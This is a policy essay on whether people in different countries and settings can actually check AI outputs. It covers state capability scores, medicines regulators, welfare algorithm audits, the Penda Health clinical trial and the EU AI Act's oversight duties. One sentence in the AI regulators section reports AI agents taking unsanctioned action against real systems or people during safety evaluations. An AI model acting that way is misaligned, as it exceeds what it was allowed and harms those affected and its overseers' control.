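National measures of state capability mostly rely on people's judgements. Andrews and colleagues combine three of them into a score from 0 to 10, where 0 is typically Somalia and 10 typically Singapore. The three correlate above 0.83, which is reassuring, although raters can agree partly because they have heard the same things about a country. Chong and colleagues object that surveys of government quality mix up how well a government works with how corrupt it is and whether people like its policies. Their own test, which uses letters, avoids this problem but covers only one simple task.

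| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Government effectiveness, control of corruption and the rule of law | Worldwide progress, because the scale resets each year |
| International Country Risk Guide | Corruption, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy | Small changes, because bureaucratic quality runs only from 0 to 4 |
| Failed States Index, public services | Core services such as policing, roads, water and health | Whether poor services come from weak agencies or a lack of money |
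| Returned letters | Whether a post office follows one simple rule | Tasks that need judgement or meet resistance |
| Repeat readings, as in Gujarat | The gap between official reports and independent measurements | Anything outside the agency and period that researchers studied |

What the law requires is a poor measure of what happens in practice. The World Bank asked experts how long a construction permit would take in each country if everybody followed the law, and separately asked firms how long it took. The average firm waited 58 days in countries where the legal process would take less than 200 days, and 47 days where it would take more than 300. Differences between firms in the same country were much larger than this 11-day gap, so who was applying mattered more than what the law said.

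A national score is also a poor guide to any one regulator. In a Bolivian survey, public officials scored the country's ombudsman and electoral court above 80 points for service, but scored the police in the city of Santa Cruz below 30. In Yemen, staff absence ranged from 8% at some health clinics to 83% at others. India has put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars and runs elections in the world's largest democracy, but struggles to enforce its pollution rules.

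The letters show the same thing. In *Measures of mail efficiency* (2014), by Chong, La Porta and colleagues, El Salvador returned all ten letters within three months, while Brunei returned only three in total. Yet Andrews and colleagues class El Salvador's state capability as weak and Brunei's as strong. Ten letters are too few to rank countries precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who used the national scores to predict where people would reliably carry out a simple check would have wrongly chosen Brunei over El Salvador.

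National scores are useful as a starting guess. Rich countries returned far more letters on average, and a developer who knows nothing else about a ministry should expect less checking where the score is very low. But a small test of the ministry itself could easily show that guess to be wrong.

### How quickly capability grows

A country that can't check AI outputs well today may take a long time to learn. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) estimate that countries like Haiti or Liberia will need "many decades" to reach even India's moderate level of capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. They blame the slow pace partly on isomorphic mimicry, in which agencies copy the look of successful institutions without the function, and on premature load bearing, in which governments and donors give weak agencies more than they can handle.

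One of their calculations assumes that a country started from the lowest possible score at independence and has improved at a steady rate since:

years needed = (target score − current score) × years since independence ÷ (current score − lowest score)

On one index, scaled from 1 to 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 after 60 years of independence, a gain of 1.5 points. At that rate, it would need another 300 years (7.5 × 60 ÷ 1.5) to match Singapore, which scored 7.5 points higher.

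This is arithmetic rather than a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the index used. Haiti would need 583 years to reach Singapore's level on one index and 4,080 on another. The formula also gives longer times for countries that have been independent longer. Haiti became independent in 1804. A country with the same 2008 score that became independent in 1960 would appear to need less than a quarter of the time, even if its government worked no better.

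Recent trends give different answers again. *Building State Capability* reports that Haiti's score fell between 1996 and 2012, so at that pace it would never catch up. Liberia's score was rising fast enough to pass India's 2012 score in about two decades and reach "strong" capability in 33 years. But Liberia was recovering from a civil war, and that kind of rebound can't last 33 years. India's score was also falling, so other countries could catch up with it while improving less.

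Slow progress in building state capability is common but not inevitable, since South Korea, Chile and Singapore have all built strong states. Even at a pace that only a tenth of the countries exceeded, a country at the top of the "weak" category would need 78 years to become "strong". An AI company deciding whether to release a model this year shouldn't count on national capability improving much before it releases the next one.

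A single agency can change faster. False audit reports in Gujarat fell by 80% within a two-year experiment, while India's national score was drifting down. The researchers raised a central fund to pay the auditors, so the regulator might not have been able to keep the system going alone. Pritchett and colleagues warn that projects with their own money and staff often succeed without ever becoming the normal way of working. If a developer's argument relies on a recently reformed agency, the most useful evidence would be an independent recheck of the agency's work after the outside money and researchers have gone.

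## Which deployment settings lack verification capacity?

A developer can't look up whether anyone in a given country will check its model's work. General measures of state capability agree with one another, but newer indexes of government AI readiness mostly don't. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven of these newer indexes that found an average correlation of only 33–47%. It is more useful to ask, for each setting, who would do the checking, how many of them there are, and whether they could act in time. Some rich countries also do badly on these questions.

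### Clinics and medicines regulators

A national regulator may assess a clinical AI tool before it goes on sale and monitor it for harm afterwards, and a clinician may check each recommendation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) grades medicines regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool, on which level 3 out of 4 means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), regulators in 62 member states had reached at least level 3 by December 2025 or were on one of WHO's lists of trusted regulators. That is about a third of WHO's 194 members. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that 70% of countries have weak or inadequate oversight of medicines and vaccines.

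These agencies can improve faster than national scores suggest. The WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reports that seven regulators in its region were at level 3, up from two in 2018. By August 2026, ten African countries had reached that level, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). That count includes Egypt, which belongs to a different WHO region. WHO had formally benchmarked only 15 regulators in the African region by 2025, so a few others may qualify for level 3 but not have been assessed.

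But the grade is for medicines and vaccines. Many regulators treat medical AI as a medical device, if they regulate it at all, and WHO considers oversight of devices worse. It added devices to the benchmarking tool only in 2025. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that WHO's first interim list of trusted device regulators has 12 names. WHO has yet to evaluate those regulators for full status. A country whose regulator is good at testing vaccines may have nobody who can assess software that reads X-rays. Device rules may also not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a nurse opens on a phone.

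Regulators with limited capacity can rely on assessments by stronger ones. Zambia approved the HIV-prevention drug lenacapavir in 12 working days by drawing on assessments from regulators that WHO trusts. This works well for a drug because the drug is the same in Lusaka as in London. An AI model may also be the same, but the patients, the equipment and the people reading its advice differ. Another regulator's approval can therefore cover the upstream part of a safety case but leave the downstream part untested.

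Fewer regulators are good at detecting harm once a product is in use. WHO counts 20 member states at level 3 or 4 for tracking the side effects of medicines, but that figure seems to cover only regulators it has benchmarked, so it probably omits some rich countries with good systems. WHO's global database received 3.2 million reports of side effects in 2025. About 82,000 of them, under 3%, came from the African region, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. Africans take fewer medicines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If clinics rarely report bad drug reactions to a programme that has existed since 1968, an AI company shouldn't expect them to report bad recommendations from its model.

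That leaves the clinician to do the checking. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya and many other places, patients often see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma instead. The doctors in the intensive care experiment could ask for a senior opinion when they were unsure, but a clinical officer may have no senior colleague to ask.

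Clinicians also can't detect some faults by looking at one patient at a time. Robot Laura, an AI system in Brazil, warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate, and by 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of the system by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms. Among patients aged 18 to 39 in one hospital's records, a high-risk prediction was correct 67.9% of the time for men and 39.3% of the time for women. The system also missed deterioration more often in the younger women. A nurse who responded conscientiously to every alert might never have noticed either pattern, because each appears only when someone pools thousands of records.

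The Inter-American Development Bank paid for that audit, and Eticas published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published independent audit of any AI system, medical or otherwise, in use in sub-Saharan Africa.

### Languages that few reviewers can read

Volunteers check the pages on Wikipedia. An editor will probably notice a badly translated page in the English edition, but an edition in a small language may have no regular editor who can tell that the page is bad.

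MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* audited the Wikipedia edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated portions. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had published virtually every article on the Greenlandic edition, which has since shut down. Closing a whole website removes errors that nobody can repair page by page, but it also removes whatever was good.

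These figures measure how much text came from machines, not how many serious mistakes it contains, and some of the sentences may be fine. The larger worry is that uncorrected bad translations can become training material for the next model and make it translate worse. AI models learn languages from text on the internet, and Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source for a language with few speakers. The formula for uncaught errors treats the model's error rate and reviewer coverage as separate numbers, but here low coverage today can raise the error rate later.

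A developer will also struggle to measure that error rate, since it needs speakers of the language to do so. Suppose a hospital used a model to translate discharge instructions into Inuktitut. A bilingual nurse could check them. Without one, the hospital might have the model translate the instructions back into English and compare the result with the original, but the model could easily mistranslate the same word in both directions.

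Small newsrooms have a milder form of this problem, because their staff can at least read what they publish. Where one journalist prompts the model, edits the story and posts it, the only check is that journalist's own reading. Anthropic's Usage Policy requires a qualified professional to review automatically generated journalism, and this journalist would meet that requirement. Larger publications have fact-checkers, whose job is to doubt a story that somebody else wants to print. Readers may report mistakes afterwards, which helps correct the record but comes too late to count as downstream verification.

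### Welfare ministries and other public bodies

When a ministry uses an algorithm to decide which families to visit or which claims to examine, caseworkers are usually the people who could catch its errors. An independent audit is the main way for outsiders to find out whether the system works and whether caseworkers can notice when it doesn't.

Independent audits are rare in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but for most, they couldn't establish who runs the system or whether it is still in use. By contrast, a British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, employing more than 12,500 people. The comparison is loose, because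 a firm that sells assurance may never publish an audit of a welfare system.

The count also calls for caution because both writers publish through Eticas, which conducts audits and supplied many of those they counted. Eticas has an interest in finding that more audits are needed. More audits also exist than have been published, since two of Eticas's own remain unreleased.

One of those two shows the kind of flaw that may exist in systems outsiders never see. A Latin American government (Galdon Clavell and Magaard keep the country anonymous) scores 3.9 million children on the risk that their rights will be violated. Every month, local offices in the pilot areas get a list of children in the top 5%. Eticas audited the model in 2019 and 2020 and found that it instead predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because that was the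 outcome it could predict best. A child whose case had never reached the agency might therefore get a low risk score.

The developers reported that the model scored 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranks all children by risk. That score is easy to inflate when the event is rare, and only about three in 1,000 children were separated from their families. At the cut-off officials used, the model missed about one in four of the children who were separated.

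By those figures, roughly 50 out of 1,000 children would be on the list, and only about two of them would go on to enter the separation programme. A careful caseworker could look into all 50 and set aside those who seemed safe. But the third child who would enter the programme isn't on the list, so checking it, however carefully, would not find that child. Lawyers have a similar problem when an AI draft leaves out a precedent. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data, and a caseworker could not learn this from a list of names.

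Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and Eticas assumes the system is still running.

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records across databases, but it didn't get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. Courts can sometimes order access. In Buenos Aires, a lawsuit led to a court-ordered examination of a facial recognition system that the law allowed only for finding fugitives. Experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Argentina therefore had an institution that could detect and stop the misuse, but only after thousands of unlawful searches.

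Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is money rather than capacity. They say nobody with power over these systems has to pay for an evaluation, so few people learn to do one. Eticas's thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which a German development programme supported, are some evidence for this. The local teams willingly shared their code, data and models, and every assessment found problems they could act on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants.

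That would probably help, as long as the organisation under audit doesn't choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. But a funder that has publicly backed a project may not want the public to learn that it works badly. The international institution that had funded the child-welfare system prompted the audit, and the report still went unpublished.

People affected by a decision could also do some of the checking, since a claimant often knows before anyone else that it is wrong. But claimants have to know that a system made the decision and where to object. Albayaydh and Flechais describe a household in Amman where a domestic worker doesn't know that the living room camera streams to a phone. Although Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, the worker couldn't name anywhere to complain.

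National assessments tend to miss this. Albayaydh and Flechais examine a cybersecurity model that assessors have used in more than 85 countries. It relies mainly on workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups. A country can score well on public awareness for running a campaign, even if few people heard it.

### AI regulators

A regulator's job would be to find out whether a model is dangerous and whether hospitals, ministries and companies are doing the checking they promised, rather than to read each of a chatbot's answers.

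*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Switzerland, Brazil, India and Kenya. Four in five of the public bodies it maps have mandates older than general-purpose AI, so a data protection office or a financial regulator may have added AI to its existing work. Almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on what it finds.

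Of the three parts of verification capacity, these evaluators may have detection but not correction. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times during ten of its evaluation runs. This information is valuable, and few other institutions could have produced it. But the institute isn't a regulator, so if a developer disagreed about what to do next, someone else would have to decide.

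Public bodies also tend to get involved late. Schwab and colleagues found rules that require an authority to assess the large-scale risks of AI, but none that require it to do so before a model's release. Companies may do their own assessments earlier, but fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment rules require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Even a competent, well-staffed regulator could therefore fail to see an assessment that would have alarmed it.

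National wealth is a poor guide to which countries lack verification capacity. Switzerland had no rules specific to general-purpose AI on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting. Kenya and Japan both had provisions in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined, though none were binding. South Africa had none after its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026. South Africa's medicines regulator is one of the ten in Africa at level 3, but a regulator's ability to inspect vaccine factories doesn't give its country any ability to inspect AI models.

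The EU has the strongest powers of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Its AI Act places binding duties on companies whose models carry systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of a whole sector or society. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study with comparable duties in force across its economy. But the study covers what each authority may do, not whether it has the staff, budget or technical skill to do it. An authority that can demand a developer's safety documents gains little from that power if it has no engineers who can tell when the documents are wrong.

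A developer that counts on European authorities to catch its mistakes should therefore ask them for the same evidence it would want from a small ministry. Useful evidence would include how many people can test a model, how many models they tested last year, and how long it took them to get a fault fixed. Total headcount would overstate a large authority's capacity to test models, because most of its employees may work on guidance, complaints or other laws.

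### When the alternative is no second opinion

Settings with few people to check an AI's output may also have few experts, so people there may need the AI more. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that healthcare could have prevented occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of these patients got poor care, so an AI tool that makes mistakes could still leave them better off.

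The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers use AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model. The officer examines the patient and types notes, and the tool reads them and raises an alert if the diagnosis or treatment looks wrong. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Njeri describes hearing a whoosh when listening to an infant through the stethoscope. Njeri credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and says that otherwise "that child would have just gone home".

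Penda's first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At Penda alone, that would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The clinics had to fit the tool into the normal course of a visit and encourage staff to use it, so a hospital that only bought a licence might see less benefit.

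Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 to find out whether patients got better. They assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
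| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Serious adverse events (deaths and hospital stays) | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups weren't evenly spread across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 401 saw one without it. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of the serious events.

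Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and experts more often rated their diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate, but the trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs. The better decisions officers recorded may not have changed what patients received, or most of these patients might have recovered anyway.

The trial also provides evidence on how well the officers checked the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the officer's response justified in only 28% of cases.

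The panel may have judged the officers too harshly, since the officers had the patient in front of them. But the AI's advice was usually sound, and the officers often failed to make full use of it. If Penda had instead relied on officers to catch the AI's mistakes, these figures would give little confidence that they could. Penda's actual arrangement is safer because the officers form their own view first and the AI then checks it. When the AI misses an error, the patient is usually no worse off than with an officer working alone, unless officers grow careless because they expect an alert.

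The Penda studies support using AI as a second reader, at about four US cents a patient. They don't test what happens without a clinician, because both groups of patients saw one. They therefore don't show whether a chatbot would help a parent 50 kilometres from the nearest clinic who asks about a feverish child. It could well be better than nothing, but that needs its own trial. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that the results may also not carry over to rich countries, where standards of care are already high.

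### Less checked or worse off?

A setting with very little checking can still gain from AI, because whether people are worse off depends on what they had before. Suppose that in the invented hospital group (setting A) and small ministry (setting B), before they adopted AI, staff doing the same work made 500 serious errors a month in setting A and 3,000 in setting B.

| | Serious errors before AI | Serious errors that get through with AI | Change |
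|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 500 | about 737 | 47% more |
| Setting B | 3,000 | 1,880 | 37% fewer |

The ministry is better off with the model even though it barely checks anything, while the hospital group is worse off despite checking carefully. A developer that refused to sell to the ministry because it had too few reviewers would be withholding the model from the customer that would gain more.

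This comparison can make the AI look better than it is, because it assumes that errors are equally serious before and after and that the ministry makes the same number of decisions. If the model makes decisions so cheap that the ministry makes twice as many, the errors that get through rise to 3,760, though some of the extra decisions will have helped people. Errors by different officials also tend to affect different people, whereas a model can make the same mistake about the same group every time, as Robot Laura did with younger women, and the total wouldn't show it.

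An unchecked AI is not always better than nothing. On the Greenlandic Wikipedia, the alternative to a machine-made page was often no page at all, yet that edition still closed. Unlike a missing page, a machine-made page can mislead readers and add bad Greenlandic to the data used to train later models.

A developer can therefore argue honestly for deploying a model in a setting with little checking, but has to show that the model, with its errors mostly uncaught, does less harm than people suffer now. The evidence would be a measurement of the present error rate and, ideally, a trial like Penda's, not the number of reviewers.

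### A short test for deployers

Before relying on a safety case that counts on people to catch errors, a deployer can work through five steps:

1. Name the people who will check the outputs. If nobody can name them, coverage is zero.
2. Divide the number of outputs they can read properly in a month by the number the model will produce. Coverage can't be higher than the result.
3. Give them a sample of outputs with planted errors, in the language and subject they will have to check, during an ordinary working day. The share they find is the detection rate. Include omissions as well as false statements.
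4. Time how long it takes them to stop an error once they have noticed it, and compare that with how quickly the harm would follow.
5. Find recent cases in which one of them overruled a system or a manager and the decision stood. If there are none, assume that correction is low.

The deployer then multiplies the coverage, detection and correction rates. If the result is smaller than the share of errors that the safety case assumes people will catch, the assumption fails in that setting. Where the safety case doesn't state this share, the deployer should ask the developer for it, and treat the assumption as failed if any of the three rates is close to zero or unmeasured.

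A Wikipedia edition with no fluent editors fails the first step. The child-welfare system passes that step because caseworkers receive the lists, but it fails the third because they can't find the children the lists leave out. Penda can name its officers, and they have the authority to act, but their responses to the alerts suggest that the third step is worth running before anyone relies on them to catch the AI's errors.

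A deployer that fails the test may still have good reason to use the model if it can show that people are worse off without it. It should then judge the model by its full error rate, without counting on reviewers to catch any errors.

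## How do verification rules mislead where they cannot be enforced?

A ministry that failed every step of this test could still show a developer a law that requires human review of AI decisions. The officials who wrote the law might fully intend to carry it out. But a government can pass a law much faster than it can train reviewers, and it often gains a good deal just from passing it.

### Why copying the form pays

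The term "isomorphic mimicry" comes from sociology and, before that, biology. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp gets some of the wasp's protection. Pritchett and colleagues apply the term to agencies that protect themselves by looking like effective ones.

One of their examples is the Solomon Islands, where a large international mission helped restore order after violence in the early 2000s. Its showpieces were a modern courthouse and jail, which cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, and the jail held only a handful of inmates. Magistrates seldom visited, officials were paid when funds were available, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

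This can happen without anyone being dishonest. An agency needs to persuade other people that it deserves its budget and powers, either with results or by adopting laws and structures that have worked elsewhere. A weak agency can adopt a new procedure in months, and everyone can see it, while results may take years and often nobody measures them.

The head of the agency also runs less risk by adopting international best practice. If it fails, they can say that the experts recommended it, whereas they would take the blame for a failed home-made solution. Junior staff similarly learn that following the procedure is safer than solving the problem.

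The government gains time because it can answer critics at home and lenders abroad by pointing to a new statute, even though the ability to enforce it might take decades to build.

Donors gain something they can report. An aid agency has to account for its money each year, and it can count the training sessions it paid for and the reforms a government passed, whereas shorter queues at the courthouse might take ten years to appear. If a project fails, the agency would also rather have funded a recognised model than an experiment.

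An agency's failure hurts the people who depend on it, and they usually have little say in how it runs. When the failure becomes obvious, the usual responses are a better policy, more training, a separate project with its own staff, or more money. These are all reasonable, but they leave the borrowed structure in place. The justification for keeping it is that, as Pritchett and colleagues put it, "it works in Denmark". Few people propose cutting a policy back to what the agency can do, because that looks unambitious.

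This theory about incentives rests on case studies and on evidence that state capability grows slowly. It doesn't give outsiders a reliable way to tell camouflage from honest but unfinished reform. But for a developer who wants to know whether anyone checks a model's work, both have the same result.

### Too much, too soon

Premature load bearing, which means taking on too much work too early, makes the problem worse. A young agency that copies a strong agency's structure tends to get the strong agency's workload too, which may be more than it can handle. Staff fall behind and cut corners. The public stops taking the new rules seriously, politicians lose interest, and the agency misses the chance to learn on easier tasks.

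Something similar happened in Mozambique, which rewrote its budget laws and installed an advanced information system. On a donor-designed scorecard, the indicators for changes on paper averaged a B, while those for what officials do averaged a C. Officials said the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

Lack of money partly explains why some governments can't enforce their rules. Curtain (2011), in *Confronting capability traps*, blames consultants who press for hasty changes. A reader working in Jakarta replied that Australia's government could spend about $15,000 a year on each resident and Indonesia's about $500. The same rule would be far harder to carry out in Indonesia.

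An AI law could easily leave a small data protection office with time only for paperwork. Suppose the office has six staff and the law requires it to register every high-risk AI system, inspect the reviewers and investigate complaints. It will probably start with the register, because companies send in the forms themselves. If the forms take up all its time, the country will have a complete register but no inspections.

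### More AI rules, less force

AI rules have spread quickly in developing countries. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, assessed government policy in 135 countries between November 2023 and September 2025. They looked for frameworks (laws, policies or strategies) in 17 areas, such as human oversight and redress. Since the first edition, the average number of areas covered per country had risen by 83% in the Global South, from 2.5 to 4.7, and by 35% in the Global North, from 8.2 to 11.1.

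Most of the new rules in the Global South have no legal force. Frameworks there were non-binding in 78% of the cases where they covered an area, compared with 42% in the Global North. Of the 76 gains in enforceability between the two editions, 67 were in the Global North, and the EU AI Act accounted for 51.

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of those in the Global South. Even this evidence is often thin. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops to implement their frameworks, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. This is roughly what the theory of mimicry predicts, since training is easy to arrange and count.

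For human oversight, 53% of countries had a framework and 26% had any government initiative. The gap appears in wealthier regions too. In Europe, the figures were 84% and 38%, partly because EU law automatically gives every member state a framework, while the researchers looked for initiatives country by country. They also counted only what they could verify publicly, so the figures may understate what some governments are doing.

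A small state may be wise to begin with a non-binding guideline, which isn't necessarily mimicry because it carries no promise of enforcement. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who runs a charitable foundation, argues that Global South governments lack bargaining power rather than legal skill, because they depend on technology that foreign companies control. Dhar also warns that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to act on it may fade.

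Richer countries follow a similar pattern. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas of AI governance they examined. But only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

### Europe's oversight duties and their copies

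The EU AI Act has the best-known rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that makes the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the customer to carry out, and in the second case the law lets the provider make checking the customer's duty.

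The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers the customer, or deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and report the problem.

These duties are sensible, and the reference to authority is especially welcome. But neither article specifies how many outputs a person must read, how long they should have for each, or what share of errors they should catch. The closest they come to a number is a rule that two competent people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it counts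 as disproportionate under the law.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

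A system on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The same regulation softened a duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The delay avoids relying on institutions before they are ready, though critics may also see it as a retreat. It implies that some of the world's richest states were not ready to enforce these duties two years after the Act entered into force.

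The delay also shows how easily a reader can mistake a rule for a working safeguard. EU countries get credit in the index for binding frameworks on human oversight, though the AI Act's main duties on it will not apply to anyone for more than a year. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, a readiness framework for organisations outside Europe published in October 2026, still states that important high-risk requirements began to apply in August.

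Other countries have already borrowed from the Act. According to The Star's *Brave new world* (2026), countries from Brazil to the United Arab Emirates are choosing between risk-based rules like the EU's and looser guidelines that favour innovation. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the Vietnamese law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. The law's duties for high-risk systems include human oversight, risk assessments, incident reports and entry in a national database, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*.

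Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law and 33 others on 10 December 2025, and the AI law took effect less than three months later. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that Vietnam borrowed the Act's structure and terms "without fully importing its institutional foundations". Companies classify the risk of their own systems and notify a ministry, so they have a reason to choose too low a category. Seventeen of the law's 35 articles leave details for the government to settle later.

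But Vietnam's law is not just a copy, since much of it promotes a domestic AI industry, as MediaLaws points out. MediaLaws adds that the law's lighter procedures may suit a country that can't afford Europe's. Pritchett and colleagues would probably approve of fitting the law to the country's means. It is too early to tell whether the oversight will happen, and a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

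Complaints about such laws also call for caution. Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's new AI law balances innovation push with tight state control* quotes a trade group that warns of bottlenecks when governments rush. The warning fits the theory of premature load bearing, but the group represents Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which would have to follow the rules. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a broader concern from critics who doubt that poorer countries following European models have the capacity to enforce them.

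### What a rule reveals about capacity

Seeing a verification rule should still make a developer a little more confident that somebody checks. The increase should be smaller if settings without real checking often adopt the same rule.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 out of 100 settings have real verification capacity, and that 27 of them (90%) adopt a rule requiring human review. If 20% of the other 70 settings also adopt it, that adds 14, and about two thirds of all adopters have real verification capacity. If 80% do, because the rule is easy to copy and donors encourage it, that adds 56, and the share with real capacity falls to about one third.

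| | 20% of weak settings adopt the rule | 80% of weak settings adopt the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settings with the rule and real capacity | 27 | 27 |
| Settings with the rule but no real capacity | 14 | 56 |
| Chance that a setting with the rule has capacity | 66% | 33% |
| Chance that a setting without the rule has capacity | 5% | 18% |

Before looking at the rule, a developer would put the chance that a setting is capable at 30%. Where weak settings usually copy the rule (the right-hand column), seeing it raises that chance only to 33% (27 ÷ 83), so about two out of three settings with the rule are not capable. It is therefore a mistake to infer that a setting with the rule is probably capable because nearly every capable setting has the rule.

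The absence of a rule is more informative there. It lowers the chance that a setting is capable from 30% to 18%, because nearly all capable settings have adopted one.

The same rule can also become weaker evidence over time. If capable countries adopt it first and weaker ones follow, a developer who learned to trust it in the early years will be too confident later. The rapid spread of frameworks is therefore a reason to rely less on each new one, unless enforcement has grown too.

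A direct test would be much more useful. Suppose 80% of capable settings and 10% of the others would pass a test with planted errors. A setting that passed would then have a 77% chance of being capable, even if the developer knew nothing about its laws.

### How an empty rule does harm

An empty rule might seem harmless, since nobody was checking before it either. But people change what they do because of it.

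A developer may count a verification rule as a safeguard even where it cannot be enforced. Suppose the developer assumes in its safety case that all 83 settings with the rule resemble the well-staffed hospital group in the earlier example, where about 737 of 2,000 serious errors go uncaught each month. If 56 of them instead resemble the small ministry, where 1,880 go uncaught, the average across all 83 is about 1,508. The developer would then have understated uncaught errors by about half, and might have kept a safeguard of its own had it known.

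Deployers may also become less careful. A hospital manager who thinks the law already guarantees review has less reason to pay for reviewers, and a minister can tell parliament that a human makes every decision. Ben Green objected to human oversight policies partly because they make faulty systems look acceptable. It is uncertain how often this happens, but reviewers check less when they think errors are unlikely, and their managers may well do the same.

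When verification rules aren't enforced, the blame for a bad decision can fall on the person who approved it. Suppose a ministry requires a caseworker to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Under the EU's rules, the ministry would be at fault for not giving the caseworker proper support. But if no regulator enforces that duty, the only evidence may be a record that the caseworker approved the decision. The ministry can then discipline the caseworker and leave the system unchanged.

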